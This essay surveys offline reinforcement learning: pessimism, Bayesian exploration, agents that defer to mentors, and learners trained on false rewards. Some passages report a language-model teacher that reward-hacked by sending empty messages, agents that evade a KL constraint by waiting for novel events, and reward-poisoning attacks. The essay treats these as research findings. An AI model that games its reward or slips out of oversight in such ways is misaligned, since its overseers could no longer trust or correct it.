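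Trying a bad arm lowers the expected total by at most 5, because the agent usually stops after ten pulls. Finding a good one increases the reward for the rest of the run. This advantage disappears if the agent acts only once, because it has no later rounds in which to use what it learned.

Sentenac and colleagues find the same dependence on time when every arm has some records. Pessimism suits a short deployment with unbalanced records, while optimism suits a long one. LCB can get stuck because an arm it never pulls gets no new records to raise its score. Over T rounds, its worst-case loss against the best arm grows like T/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records for the rarest arm. UCB's loss eventually grows only like √(kT), where k is the number of arms. With two arms, 10 records of the rarer one and 10,000 rounds, the losses are about 3,200 for LCB and 140 for UCB, leaving out constants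 and logarithms.

Later training may not repair an omission either. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that when offline training gives an action almost no probability, later online training may struggle to recover it, because the agent rarely takes the action and so has little chance to learn that it works. They want offline training to leave uncertain actions some probability whenever the policy will keep learning.

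### Results on 33 datasets

Ni, Derman and colleagues extended the approach to simulated robots with a method called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models of the environment, treats them as samples from the posterior, and trains an agent with memory on trajectories those models generate, without penalizing uncertainty.

Removing the penalty brings back the overestimation that pessimism was meant to prevent. NEUBAY reduces it by simulating very long trajectories, often hundreds of steps. The estimate of future value at the end of an H-step trajectory is weighted by γᴴ, so longer trajectories rely on it less. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 95 percent after 5 steps and about 8 percent after 256. NEUBAY ends a trajectory early when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so it still limits how far the agent can plan beyond the data.

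The researchers compared NEUBAY with leading conservative methods on 33 datasets, which they grouped by the quality of the recorded behavior and the breadth of coverage.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The results broadly fit the view that pessimism is a bet on good data. Conservative methods usually won when the demonstrator was competent and repetitive, while the Bayesian method was often competitive when the demonstrator was poor or varied. It set the highest score to date on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But the best conservative method had the higher average in all four groups of tasks, including 83.6 against 80.1 on the main set of walking robots and 64.9 against 28.8 on mazes.

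Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself is a better test of pessimism than comparing different methods, which also differ in many other design choices. On the main walking tasks, small penalties barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets and left it largely unchanged on those containing much expert data, as we would expect from the bandit problem. There were exceptions, such as data from a hopping robot that acted at random, where a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2 even though the bet on good data should fail there.

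It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's success comes from adapting after deployment. Without memory, the agent's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the main walking tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on a second set. Benchmarks like these test a robot in the environment that produced the data, and Ni, Jain and colleagues note that such benchmarks rarely measure improvement through later interaction. The evidence for the Bayesian view is therefore strongest in the bandit, where that view's assumptions hold by construction.

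### When experimenting is the danger

The obvious reply is that pessimism is meant to prevent this kind of experiment, because in a hospital the ten trials of a treatment that does not appear in the data would be run on ten patients.

In the unseen-arm bandit, whether the unrecorded arm is worth trying depends heavily on whether a mistake is recoverable. Suppose the arm's mean reward is either 0.1 or 0.9. The ten trials lose about 4 in the bad case and gain about 40 in the good one, so they are worth making if the good case has a probability above about 9 percent. If the bad version of the arm instead wrecks the machine on the first pull and forfeits the reward for all 100 rounds, the good case needs a probability above about 56 percent.

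A Bayesian agent would make the same calculation, so averaging over possibilities doesn't by itself make an agent reckless. The agent is reckless only if its prior gives too little weight to disaster, and the data can't correct the prior about a disaster that every demonstrator avoided. NEUBAY's models make different predictions about unrecorded actions because of how neural networks happen to extrapolate, which is unrelated to a clinician's reasons for refusing to try something. A penalty protects against a bad prior of this kind even if nobody has identified the danger in advance.

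Advocates of adaptation largely accept the point. Ni, Derman and colleagues recommend their method for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical. Ni, Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that some conservatism may still be necessary. The dispute is mostly about whether pessimism should be the default when mistakes do little harm and the agent will act for a long time.

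Sentenac and colleagues offer a compromise for bandits. Their algorithm keeps an exploration budget, based on low estimates of the rewards from its experiments so far. It pulls the UCB arm when the budget is positive and the LCB arm otherwise. A single setting controls how much it explores. At 0, the algorithm is LCB. At 1, if the length of the deployment is known, the guaranteed limit on its average shortfall against the demonstrator is about twice LCB's. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the paper's experiments.

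The budget limits the total shortfall in reward, not the harm from any one experiment. That may be acceptable for choosing advertisements, but for treating patients, a designer might prefer a learner that queries a mentor about the missing treatment before trying it.

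## The view that deference requires a mentor who can be asked

On the strictest view, an agent defers only if it can hand a decision to someone who is free to decide either way. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is pessimistic and can also defer in this sense. Its pessimism and its mentor have different functions, so the agent is a good test of whether pessimism alone amounts to deference.

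### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The agent has a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. It also keeps a list of possible mentor policies, whose probabilities change whenever the mentor acts. At every step the agent:

1. collects the most probable world-models until they cover more than a share β of its belief;
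2. scores every policy by its value in the worst of these models, and finds the highest score, Y;
3. draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the value X of following that mentor policy in that world;
4. lets the mentor choose the action if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y = 0, and otherwise follows its own best-scoring policy.

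Values run from 0 to 1. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic, because it takes the worst case over more models. Suppose the agent has four world-models and must choose between the usual treatment and a new one.

| World-model | Probability | Value of usual treatment | Value of new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

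At β = 0.95 the agent considers the first three models. The new treatment is worth only 0.1 in the worst of them, so the agent gives the usual treatment and Y = 0.5. At β = 0.85 it considers only the first two and gives the new treatment.

Suppose β is still 0.95, the agent assigns a 30 percent chance to the mentor giving the new treatment, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then asks the mentor about 5 percent of the time. If the mentor gives the new treatment and patients do well, models 3 and 4 lose probability. Once models 1 and 2 together have more than 95 percent of the probability, the agent starts giving the new treatment itself. Without a mentor, it would give the usual treatment forever, because all four models make the same predictions about that treatment and its results would never change their probabilities.

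Cohen and Hutter say that pessimism is meant to discourage novelty, and that they add the mentor because pessimism also discourages exploration. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent ask. If the agent were sure that the mentor would give the usual treatment, X would always be 0.5 and the agent would never ask, however little it knew about the new treatment.

### What the mentor and the pessimism each guarantee

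Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment and that its mentor policies include the mentor's real policy. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The second result follows from the first, since the agent asks when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case.

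The guarantee always compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position. If the agent had already wrecked the machine, the mentor could do no better from there, and the agent would still meet the guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues raise this objection to a group of results, in which they include Cohen and Hutter's, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Protection against disaster therefore has to come from a third theorem, which rests on pessimism.

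Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a certain type of accident. If E is simple enough to compute, the agent's list includes a model μ_E that matches the true environment μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models have made identical predictions, so no amount of uneventful experience lowers the probability of μ_E relative to μ. If β is high enough to include μ_E, any policy that would cause E at once scores zero. The agent prefers anything with a positive score, and if nothing has one, then Y = 0 and the mentor decides. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

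1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment and c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by w(μ).

This can require extreme pessimism. With w(μ) = 10⁻⁶ and c_E = 0.001, 1 − β must be at most 10⁻¹¹ to keep the risk below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, and the agent could then use the resulting beliefs as its new prior. If that raised w(μ) to 0.5, 1 − β could be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶. A record of the mentor's actions closely resembles an offline dataset, so offline data could make this agent's pessimism more useful. The agent would still need the mentor for anything new.

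The theorem covers unprecedented events whether they are good or bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor to try a new cure, just as it leaves it to the mentor to risk a new kind of accident.

Even so, the agent doesn't become an imitator. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, whatever β is. In the LCB bandit, by contrast, a large enough penalty always makes the agent pick the demonstrator's most frequent choice. Pessimism about world-models and pessimism about counts are different enough that a conclusion about deference under one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

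All of this concerns an idealized agent. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain rates without Bayesian beliefs. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T rounds. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. *Regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

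The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may be imperfect but belongs to a class the agent knows. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*. If the mentor's action for case x′ is used in case x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

These assumptions aren't enough if the class of possible mentor policies is too rich. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in that case, the worst-case regret of any agent whose requests become rare relative to T approaches 1. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 small sections, with the safe action in one giving no information about the safe action in the others. A wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks a few hundred times in a million rounds has to guess in nearly all the sections. If half the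 guesses are wrong, its chance of surviving is a few in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

When the policy class is simple enough for ordinary online learning, asking the mentor for help works. The algorithm weights candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers, and picks one to propose an action. It then looks for an earlier, similar case in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The weighting keeps mistakes infrequent, and the check for similar cases limits the harm any one mistake can do.

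For inputs described by n numbers, regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the bounds give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 requests. With n = 14, the number of changing measurements in the vasopressin study, they give about 0.62 and 790,000 requests. Both regret and the rate of asking still go to zero as T grows, but on these bounds an agent with a realistic number of inputs would need its mentor for most decisions for a very long time.

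In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to maximizing reward when some actions are irreversible. The agent's total shortfall and its number of requests both grow more slowly than T. They measure the shortfall against a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent but then acts independently, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't be counted as a success.

### Why a copy of the mentor is weaker

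A designer who can't keep a trusted person on call might train a model to imitate that person and require the agent to stay close to the model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a much weaker requirement than staying close to the person. The paper measures the agent's distance from a reference policy by KL divergence, which is large when the agent often takes an action that the reference policy rarely takes, and infinite when the agent takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

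Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the copy, which is almost perfect but has seen limited data, gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. An agent that takes the action with certainty is infinitely far from the person but only log 22,000, or about 10, from the copy. This can happen because training makes the copy cover everything the person does without making it exclude everything the person avoids.

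Cohen and colleagues prove that more data helps with this extremely slowly when the copy is an ideal Bayesian predictor. In a new situation, such a predictor has to assign some probability to any simple behavior, because it has no evidence that the person would behave otherwise. An agent can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to a policy with nearly maximal reward. The KL divergence this adds depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal.

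Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model trained to play a teacher. It earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment, under a cap on its total KL divergence from the original model. The teacher learned to send empty messages, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a cap of 10, the teacher can adopt a behavior if its probability under the original model is at least about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who sends empty messages. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to the capped teacher's 85 percent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that training amplifies simple behaviors that the original model fails to rule out, but it doesn't show that the behavior with the highest reward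 is usually simple.

The same weakness could affect offline methods that penalize distance from an estimated behavior policy. An estimate based on counts gives an unrecorded action zero probability, but a neural network usually gives it a small positive probability, and an overestimate of the action's value can then outweigh the penalty.

Their remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If one model puts 0.9 on action A and 0.1 on B, and another puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, the imitator puts 0.6 on A and 0.1 on B. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks for help instead of acting. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A cap on the distance from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as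 the same cap on the distance from the person.

When the plausible models disagree completely, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero. No policy that acts is then within a finite distance of the imitator, so the agent has to decline to act. Cohen and colleagues recommend having people on hand when this happens, which brings back the mentor that the imitator was meant to replace. The probability of asking falls toward zero over time, since the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. That would still allow a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t, or about 6,600 requests in a million steps. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator tractably.

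### Four differences from an offline learner

Asking a mentor produces information that the dataset doesn't contain. In the example with two treatments, only the mentor's use of the new one could distinguish between the world-models, whereas SPIBB's fallback repeats the old policy's choices. A mentor may also know things that the records leave out. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, note that an expert may have side-information hidden from the learner, for instance for privacy reasons, which makes it hard for the learner to know when to defer. Cohen and Hutter's theorems don't depend on this advantage, because their mentor bases its choices on the same history the agent sees.

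An offline learner has to choose an action in an unfamiliar state even if it has no records for ranking the options. Pessimism about actions doesn't reliably keep it out of such states. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) criticizes CQL on this ground and adds a constraint that keeps the expected course of treatment within familiar states. But patients can end up in an unfamiliar state for reasons other than the learner's choices. Plaut and colleagues' agent would then ask its mentor, if its similarity measure could recognize the state as unfamiliar.

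A mentor also has a chance to correct an error, while a demonstrator can't change a recorded decision. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's choices depend on everything that has happened, so their mentor can abandon a treatment that has gone badly. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model can make mistakes but can't learn from them, because its policy is fixed. In both designs, the mentor can correct only the decisions that the agent hands over. An agent that is confident but wrong doesn't ask, and the mentor has less chance to correct errors as requests become rarer.

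An offline learner decides every case itself. An agent with a mentor lets the mentor decide some cases, but the agent chooses which ones. Cohen and Hutter don't rely on the mentor to step in uninvited because people may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. Still, an agent that asks mainly when the mentor might earn more reward is using the mentor as a source of good actions, not accepting the mentor's authority. The strict view is right that deference in its sense requires someone to defer to, but having a mentor isn't enough, because the rule for asking determines how much the agent defers and why.

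### Offline learners that can hand over

A designer can train a learner offline and still give it a way to reach a person. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system recommends a treatment, defers, collects information or escalates to a human, and that studies should state who has the authority to intervene.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) adds this option to a method much like SPIBB. Its algorithm, DPRL, recommends an action only if it has at least N∧ records and looks at least as good as the demonstrator's average in that state. If no action passes both tests, DPRL outputs DEFER. Suppose the threshold is 10, treatment A has 50 records averaging 0.50, and treatment C has three records, all successes. The demonstrator's average is about 0.53, so A fails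 the second test and C fails the first. DPRL would leave the decision to the doctor, whereas SPIBB would keep the demonstrator's mixture of treatments.

Because a real person takes over, DPRL doesn't need to know the behavior policy. Sharma and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the combined policy's return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

(V_max / (1 − γ)) √( log(C(N∧)/δ) / N∧ )

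where C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. For the five-by-five grid on which SPIBB's bound was about 128, with the same threshold of 20, this comes to at most 12.3. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 300,000 records per pair instead of 33 million. The bound is much tighter, but still far too loose for a hospital dataset.

On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, DPRL deferred more than 95 percent of the time. It was also the only method in the comparison whose estimated value exceeded the clinicians'. Sharma and colleagues see the high rate as an advantage because it leaves a short list of proposed changes for a doctor to review. The rate also suggests that the records supported few changes once the learner was allowed to defer.

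Counting records doesn't account for what will happen if the learner waits. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start with a fixed learned policy and use clinicians' records to estimate whether handing over now is better than handing over one step later. Their method hands over when the probability that doing so now is better by more than a set margin exceeds a threshold, so it can hand over before any harm appears.

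| Setting | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | Combination | Steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination scored higher than the expert alone in every setting, though in the first HIV case the difference was within the margin of error. The experts were computed policies or standard therapies, with no person to consult. The results show that switching between two policies can improve scores, but they don't test what a clinician would do with a difficult case handed over by a machine.

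Other methods hand the decision to someone else when plausible policies disagree. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) find all the near-optimal rules for choosing between two treatments and abstain on patients for whom those rules conflict. They count each such patient as receiving the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus, so their main guarantee doesn't depend on the skill of whoever takes over. The guarantee requires that every type of patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment in the data. The method therefore handles close calls between well-recorded treatments, but its guarantee doesn't cover treatments that doctors always avoided.

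In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider an imitator that moves to a new environment. It runs one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as that policy disagrees with any of a small set of others that fit equally well. To choose the set, it needs records of the states the expert visited in the new environment, though not the actions. Goel and colleagues measure the learner's performance only up to the moment it stops. That makes sense for a car that can pull over, but for a patient in septic shock, stopping treatment is itself a treatment decision, so the learner has to hand over to someone.

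These methods let offline learners hand some decisions to a person instead of guessing in unfamiliar states. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's mentor, they don't give the learner new information. The rule for handing over is fixed after training, so a doctor's answer settles one case but doesn't change how the learner handles later ones unless someone adds the answer to the data and retrains it. DPRL's guarantee also assumes that whoever answers behaves like the demonstrator in the records, which may not hold if the staff has changed. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training and must adapt to the expert's interventions when it runs.

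A mentor who can be asked must also have time to answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that hands cases to experts with limited capacity, so the burden of handing over a case varies with the situation. The model learns when to hand cases over while it is running, using delayed human feedback on the cases it has handed over. A ward that adopted DPRL at a 95 percent deferral rate would save its doctors few decisions, and a designer who lowered the threshold to save them more would rely more on the offline estimates that deferral was meant to check.

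## Evidence from training with wrong rewards

If pessimism amounts to deference to the policy that produced the data, an offline learner should behave tolerably even when its reward is wrong. Similarly, a doctor who defers to her ward's habits would still treat patients sensibly if given a badly written target, because the habits would keep her from the worst mistakes. Researchers can test this prediction about offline learners by replacing the rewards in a dataset with false ones, training on the result and scoring the learned policy by the true reward.

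Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better outcomes. On data from a mediocre policy for a simulated hopping robot, the method earned a return of 1,152 with the true rewards, 1,193 when every reward was set to the dataset's average and 964 when every reward was zero. In a maze, with data from trips between random points, replacing the true rewards lowered its score from 135 to between 30 and 35. But with all-zero rewards this method is identical to behavior cloning, so the hopping-robot result may show only that a copy of the mediocre policy did well.

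In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) also trained learners on negated rewards, which favor the opposite of the intended behavior. Some of these learners still did much better than the demonstrator, which imitation can't explain.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Suppose a learner must do well under every reward function that agrees with the records, including functions that give −R to any state-action pair outside the support. If R is large enough, leaving the support costs more than any reward inside it could repay. Li and colleagues prove that a learner this pessimistic approximately solves

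maximize J_false(π) subject to D(π) = 0

Here J_false is the return under the dataset's rewards, which may be wrong, and D(π) is the expected discounted number of steps that π spends outside the support. They call this tendency to stay inside the support the survival instinct. It applies to whole trajectories, so the learner must avoid even a well-covered action if it leads to a state the data don't cover. Behavior cloning doesn't account for where an action leads.

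The proof can require a great deal of pessimism. It uses R = K/δ + 2 to hold D(π) to about δ plus a term that shrinks with δ. K bounds the extra false reward a policy could collect by spending δ steps outside the support. With γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 200, so for δ = 0.1 the learner may have to allow for rewards of about −2,000, although the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues show that nine existing algorithms, including ATAC and value iteration with LCB, satisfy the theorem's condition when their settings make them pessimistic enough.

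Staying within the support helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call a data distribution 1/ε-*positively biased* with respect to a set of false rewards if, for every reward in the set, every policy that solves the constrained problem satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε

where J uses the true reward. Policies that only approximately solve the problem may lose slightly more. A sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data then comes within about ε of the best policy, whichever false reward from the set it receives.

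Data from an optimal demonstrator have an infinite positive bias (ε = 0), because the learner can stay within the data's support only by acting optimally. The learner has equally little choice when a mediocre demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. It then falls short of optimal by about as much as the demonstrator did but can't do much worse, so the performance floor holds even under a false reward.

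A more surprising case is *length bias*, where longer recorded trajectories are better. It can arise if someone stops the recording whenever things go badly, or if the demonstrator never takes an action that ruins its chances of doing well later. A learner that tries to stay within the data then avoids the failures, even without a reward that distinguishes them.

### A demonstrator that usually fails

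Li and colleagues illustrate length bias in a five-by-five grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key worth +1. Touching lava gives a reward of -1, and every other step before the key gives -0.01. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the demonstrator takes the best route to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

Behavior cloning follows the more common route into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration scores 0.92, the best possible result, whether the training rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

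When the rewards are negated, for example, stepping into the lava earns +1. But the data contain no actions taken from there, so the algorithm gives that state the lowest value it allows, −2 or less. The route into the lava is therefore worth about −1 at best. The route to the key is worth −0.92, before any penalty for limited counts, and the learner takes it. The +1 for touching lava can't make up for leaving the data because the algorithm sets its lowest value from the range of the false rewards.

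The learner rejects the choice the demonstrator made in four out of five episodes, so it isn't deferring to the demonstrator's usual behavior. It relies instead on the judgment of whoever stopped the recordings at the lava.

### Robots trained on false rewards

The main experiments used three false labels: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the negated true reward. Li and colleagues tried them with five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. They trained about 16,000 agents, roughly 6,600 of them only to choose settings for these experiments.

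The next table gives ATAC's 2023 scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. "Replay" data come from many stages of a demonstrator's training, and "medium-expert" data mix a mediocre policy with an expert one.

| Data | Demonstrators | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random numbers | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
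| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The true reward encourages the hopper to stay upright and move forward, so the negated reward penalizes both. Yet on the medium data, ATAC agents trained on negated rewards stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 for the demonstrator. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so the long recordings in this dataset are the successful ones, and a policy that keeps going while staying close to the data has to hop well.

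The halfcheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. ATAC with false rewards scored about the same as cloning on the medium data but much worse on the medium-expert data. Its medium-expert score with negated rewards was 41.0, almost exactly that of the mediocre demonstrator alone. This suggests that the false reward led the learner to follow the worse of the two policies in the mixture.

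Replay data fall between these cases. They contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others, so the learner needs a good reward to choose among them. Negating the rewards cut ATAC's hopper score from 101.5 to 48.1, still well above both cloning and the demonstrators.

These results complicate the advice to collect varied data. Noisy and varied records let a pessimistic learner improve on an expert when the reward is right, but they also give the learner more ways to pursue a wrong reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a similar pattern in job scheduling, where broad data from random schedules helped a conservative learner when the trajectories were complete and the reward matched the goal of finishing early. When either condition failed, the advantage shrank or reversed.

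ATAC trained with negated rewards scored at least as well as the demonstrators' average on 13 of the 15 locomotion datasets. The exceptions were the medium-expert mixtures for the walker and the halfcheetah. This is fairly good evidence for a performance floor in practice, but no theorem guarantees one when the data lack a positive bias.

Insensitivity to the reward isn't in itself a sign of pessimism. The decision transformer, which predicts the next action from past events and a target return, has no pessimistic penalty, yet it scored between 62 and 64 on the medium hopper data under every label. To measure how much the data contribute, Li and colleagues propose

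estimated positive bias = J* / (J* − lowest score with a false reward)

and count the bias as infinite if that lowest score reaches J*, the estimated best return. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah mixture. Li and colleagues recommend such tests for benchmarks in general, because a high score may otherwise reflect the dataset more than the algorithm's use of rewards.

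### How the experimenters' choices affect the result

Before training on false rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper or walker falls. Otherwise, the data would include falls, and a learner could stay within it by lying on the ground. With the true reward and the same deletion, ATAC scored 18.8 on the random hopper data, compared with 5.6 when the falls were left in. Much of the apparent advantage of false rewards in that row of the table therefore comes from deleting the falls. On the medium hopper data, the true reward with the deletion gave 88.1, so the false rewards did no harm, but they helped less than the table suggests.

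On the medium walker data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1.2 and 14.5 with the false ones. But in the same control, with the falls deleted, it also fell to 2.1 with the true reward. The low scores with false rewards are therefore weak evidence about CQL's sensitivity to them. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable without markers for the end of an episode.

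The researchers also used the true reward to choose ATAC's settings. For each dataset and false label, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score, which a designer with only the false reward couldn't do. With negated rewards, they chose β = 0.1, the available setting closest to imitation, on 11 of the 15 locomotion datasets, compared with four of the 15 with the true reward. Some of ATAC's robustness thus comes from using the true reward to decide when to keep it close to the demonstrator.

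In the robot-arm tasks, the researchers marked success as a final state, which the algorithms treat as one where the agent can stay forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. ATAC inserted a peg in 92 percent of attempts when trained with negated rewards and 82 percent with true ones, while cloning succeeded in 58 percent. ATAC opened a drawer in 69 percent of attempts with negated rewards and 72 percent with true ones, while cloning succeeded in 88 percent. Li and colleagues note that without the success markers, such data would generally have no positive bias, since successes and failures would be equally long.

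A hospital dataset would need similar care. Its records end when a patient dies, but also when a patient recovers and goes home. A learner that favors long records could prolong hospital stays unless the designer marks discharge as a good state that lasts.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found much less robustness than Li and colleagues did. On medium-expert hopper data, negated rewards cut TD3+BC's score from 105.9 to 16.9, whereas all five of Li and colleagues' algorithms scored between 88 and 96 on the same kind of data. On the walker replay data, implicit Q-learning's score fell from 80.2 to −0.2. But CQL was more robust on the medium walker data, scoring 67.7 where Li and colleagues had measured 14.5.

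The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues didn't test TD3+BC, and the falls they removed from the data and the settings they chose may explain some of the difference. If the data still include falls, an agent can fall immediately without leaving the behavior the data cover, and so avoid the penalty that the negated reward gives for each step upright.

The two papers' theories are easier to reconcile than their scores. Xu and colleagues assume that a pessimistic learner finds nearly the best policy the data support, and conclude that negating the rewards makes it find nearly the worst one. Even the worst policy that stays within the data is good if the data have a strong positive bias. Without that bias, a more capable pessimistic learner may be more dangerous than a less capable one, because it is better at optimizing the wrong reward.

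### Removing unsafe records

If staying within the data protects the learner, a designer might make the learner safer by deleting unsafe data. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some policy can stay in those states, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will very probably stay in them too. The demonstrator doesn't have to have acted safely, because the designer can remove its unsafe steps afterward.

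One test of this used 16 datasets in which simulated robots press buttons, push objects, circle an area or reach goals while avoiding hazards. ATAC and a related method, PSPI, were trained on the true rewards without any information about safety costs, after every transition that incurred such a cost had been deleted. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's safety limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best existing method designed for safety, chosen separately for each dataset, did so on seven.

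On all four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The specialized methods also struggled there, though one of them met the limit on one task. Deleting records can leave no policy that reliably stays within the remaining data, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The researchers also used measured rewards and costs to choose the settings, so the test shows that filtering can work but not that a designer could rely on it before deployment.

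### Where cloning is safer

Cloning can succeed where positive data bias is absent, because the support includes even the demonstrator's rarest actions. Li and colleagues give the example of an expert who occasionally takes a very bad action.

Suppose an expert in a two-armed bandit pulls an arm with a mean reward of 0.9 in 990 records and an arm with a mean reward of 0.1 in the other ten. Someone then reverses the rewards, so the recorded averages become 0.1 and 0.9. With L = 1.36, the LCB scores are about 0.06 for the good arm and 0.47 for the bad one. The pessimistic learner therefore picks the bad arm every time and gets an average true reward of 0.1, while a learner that copies the expert's frequencies gets 0.89.

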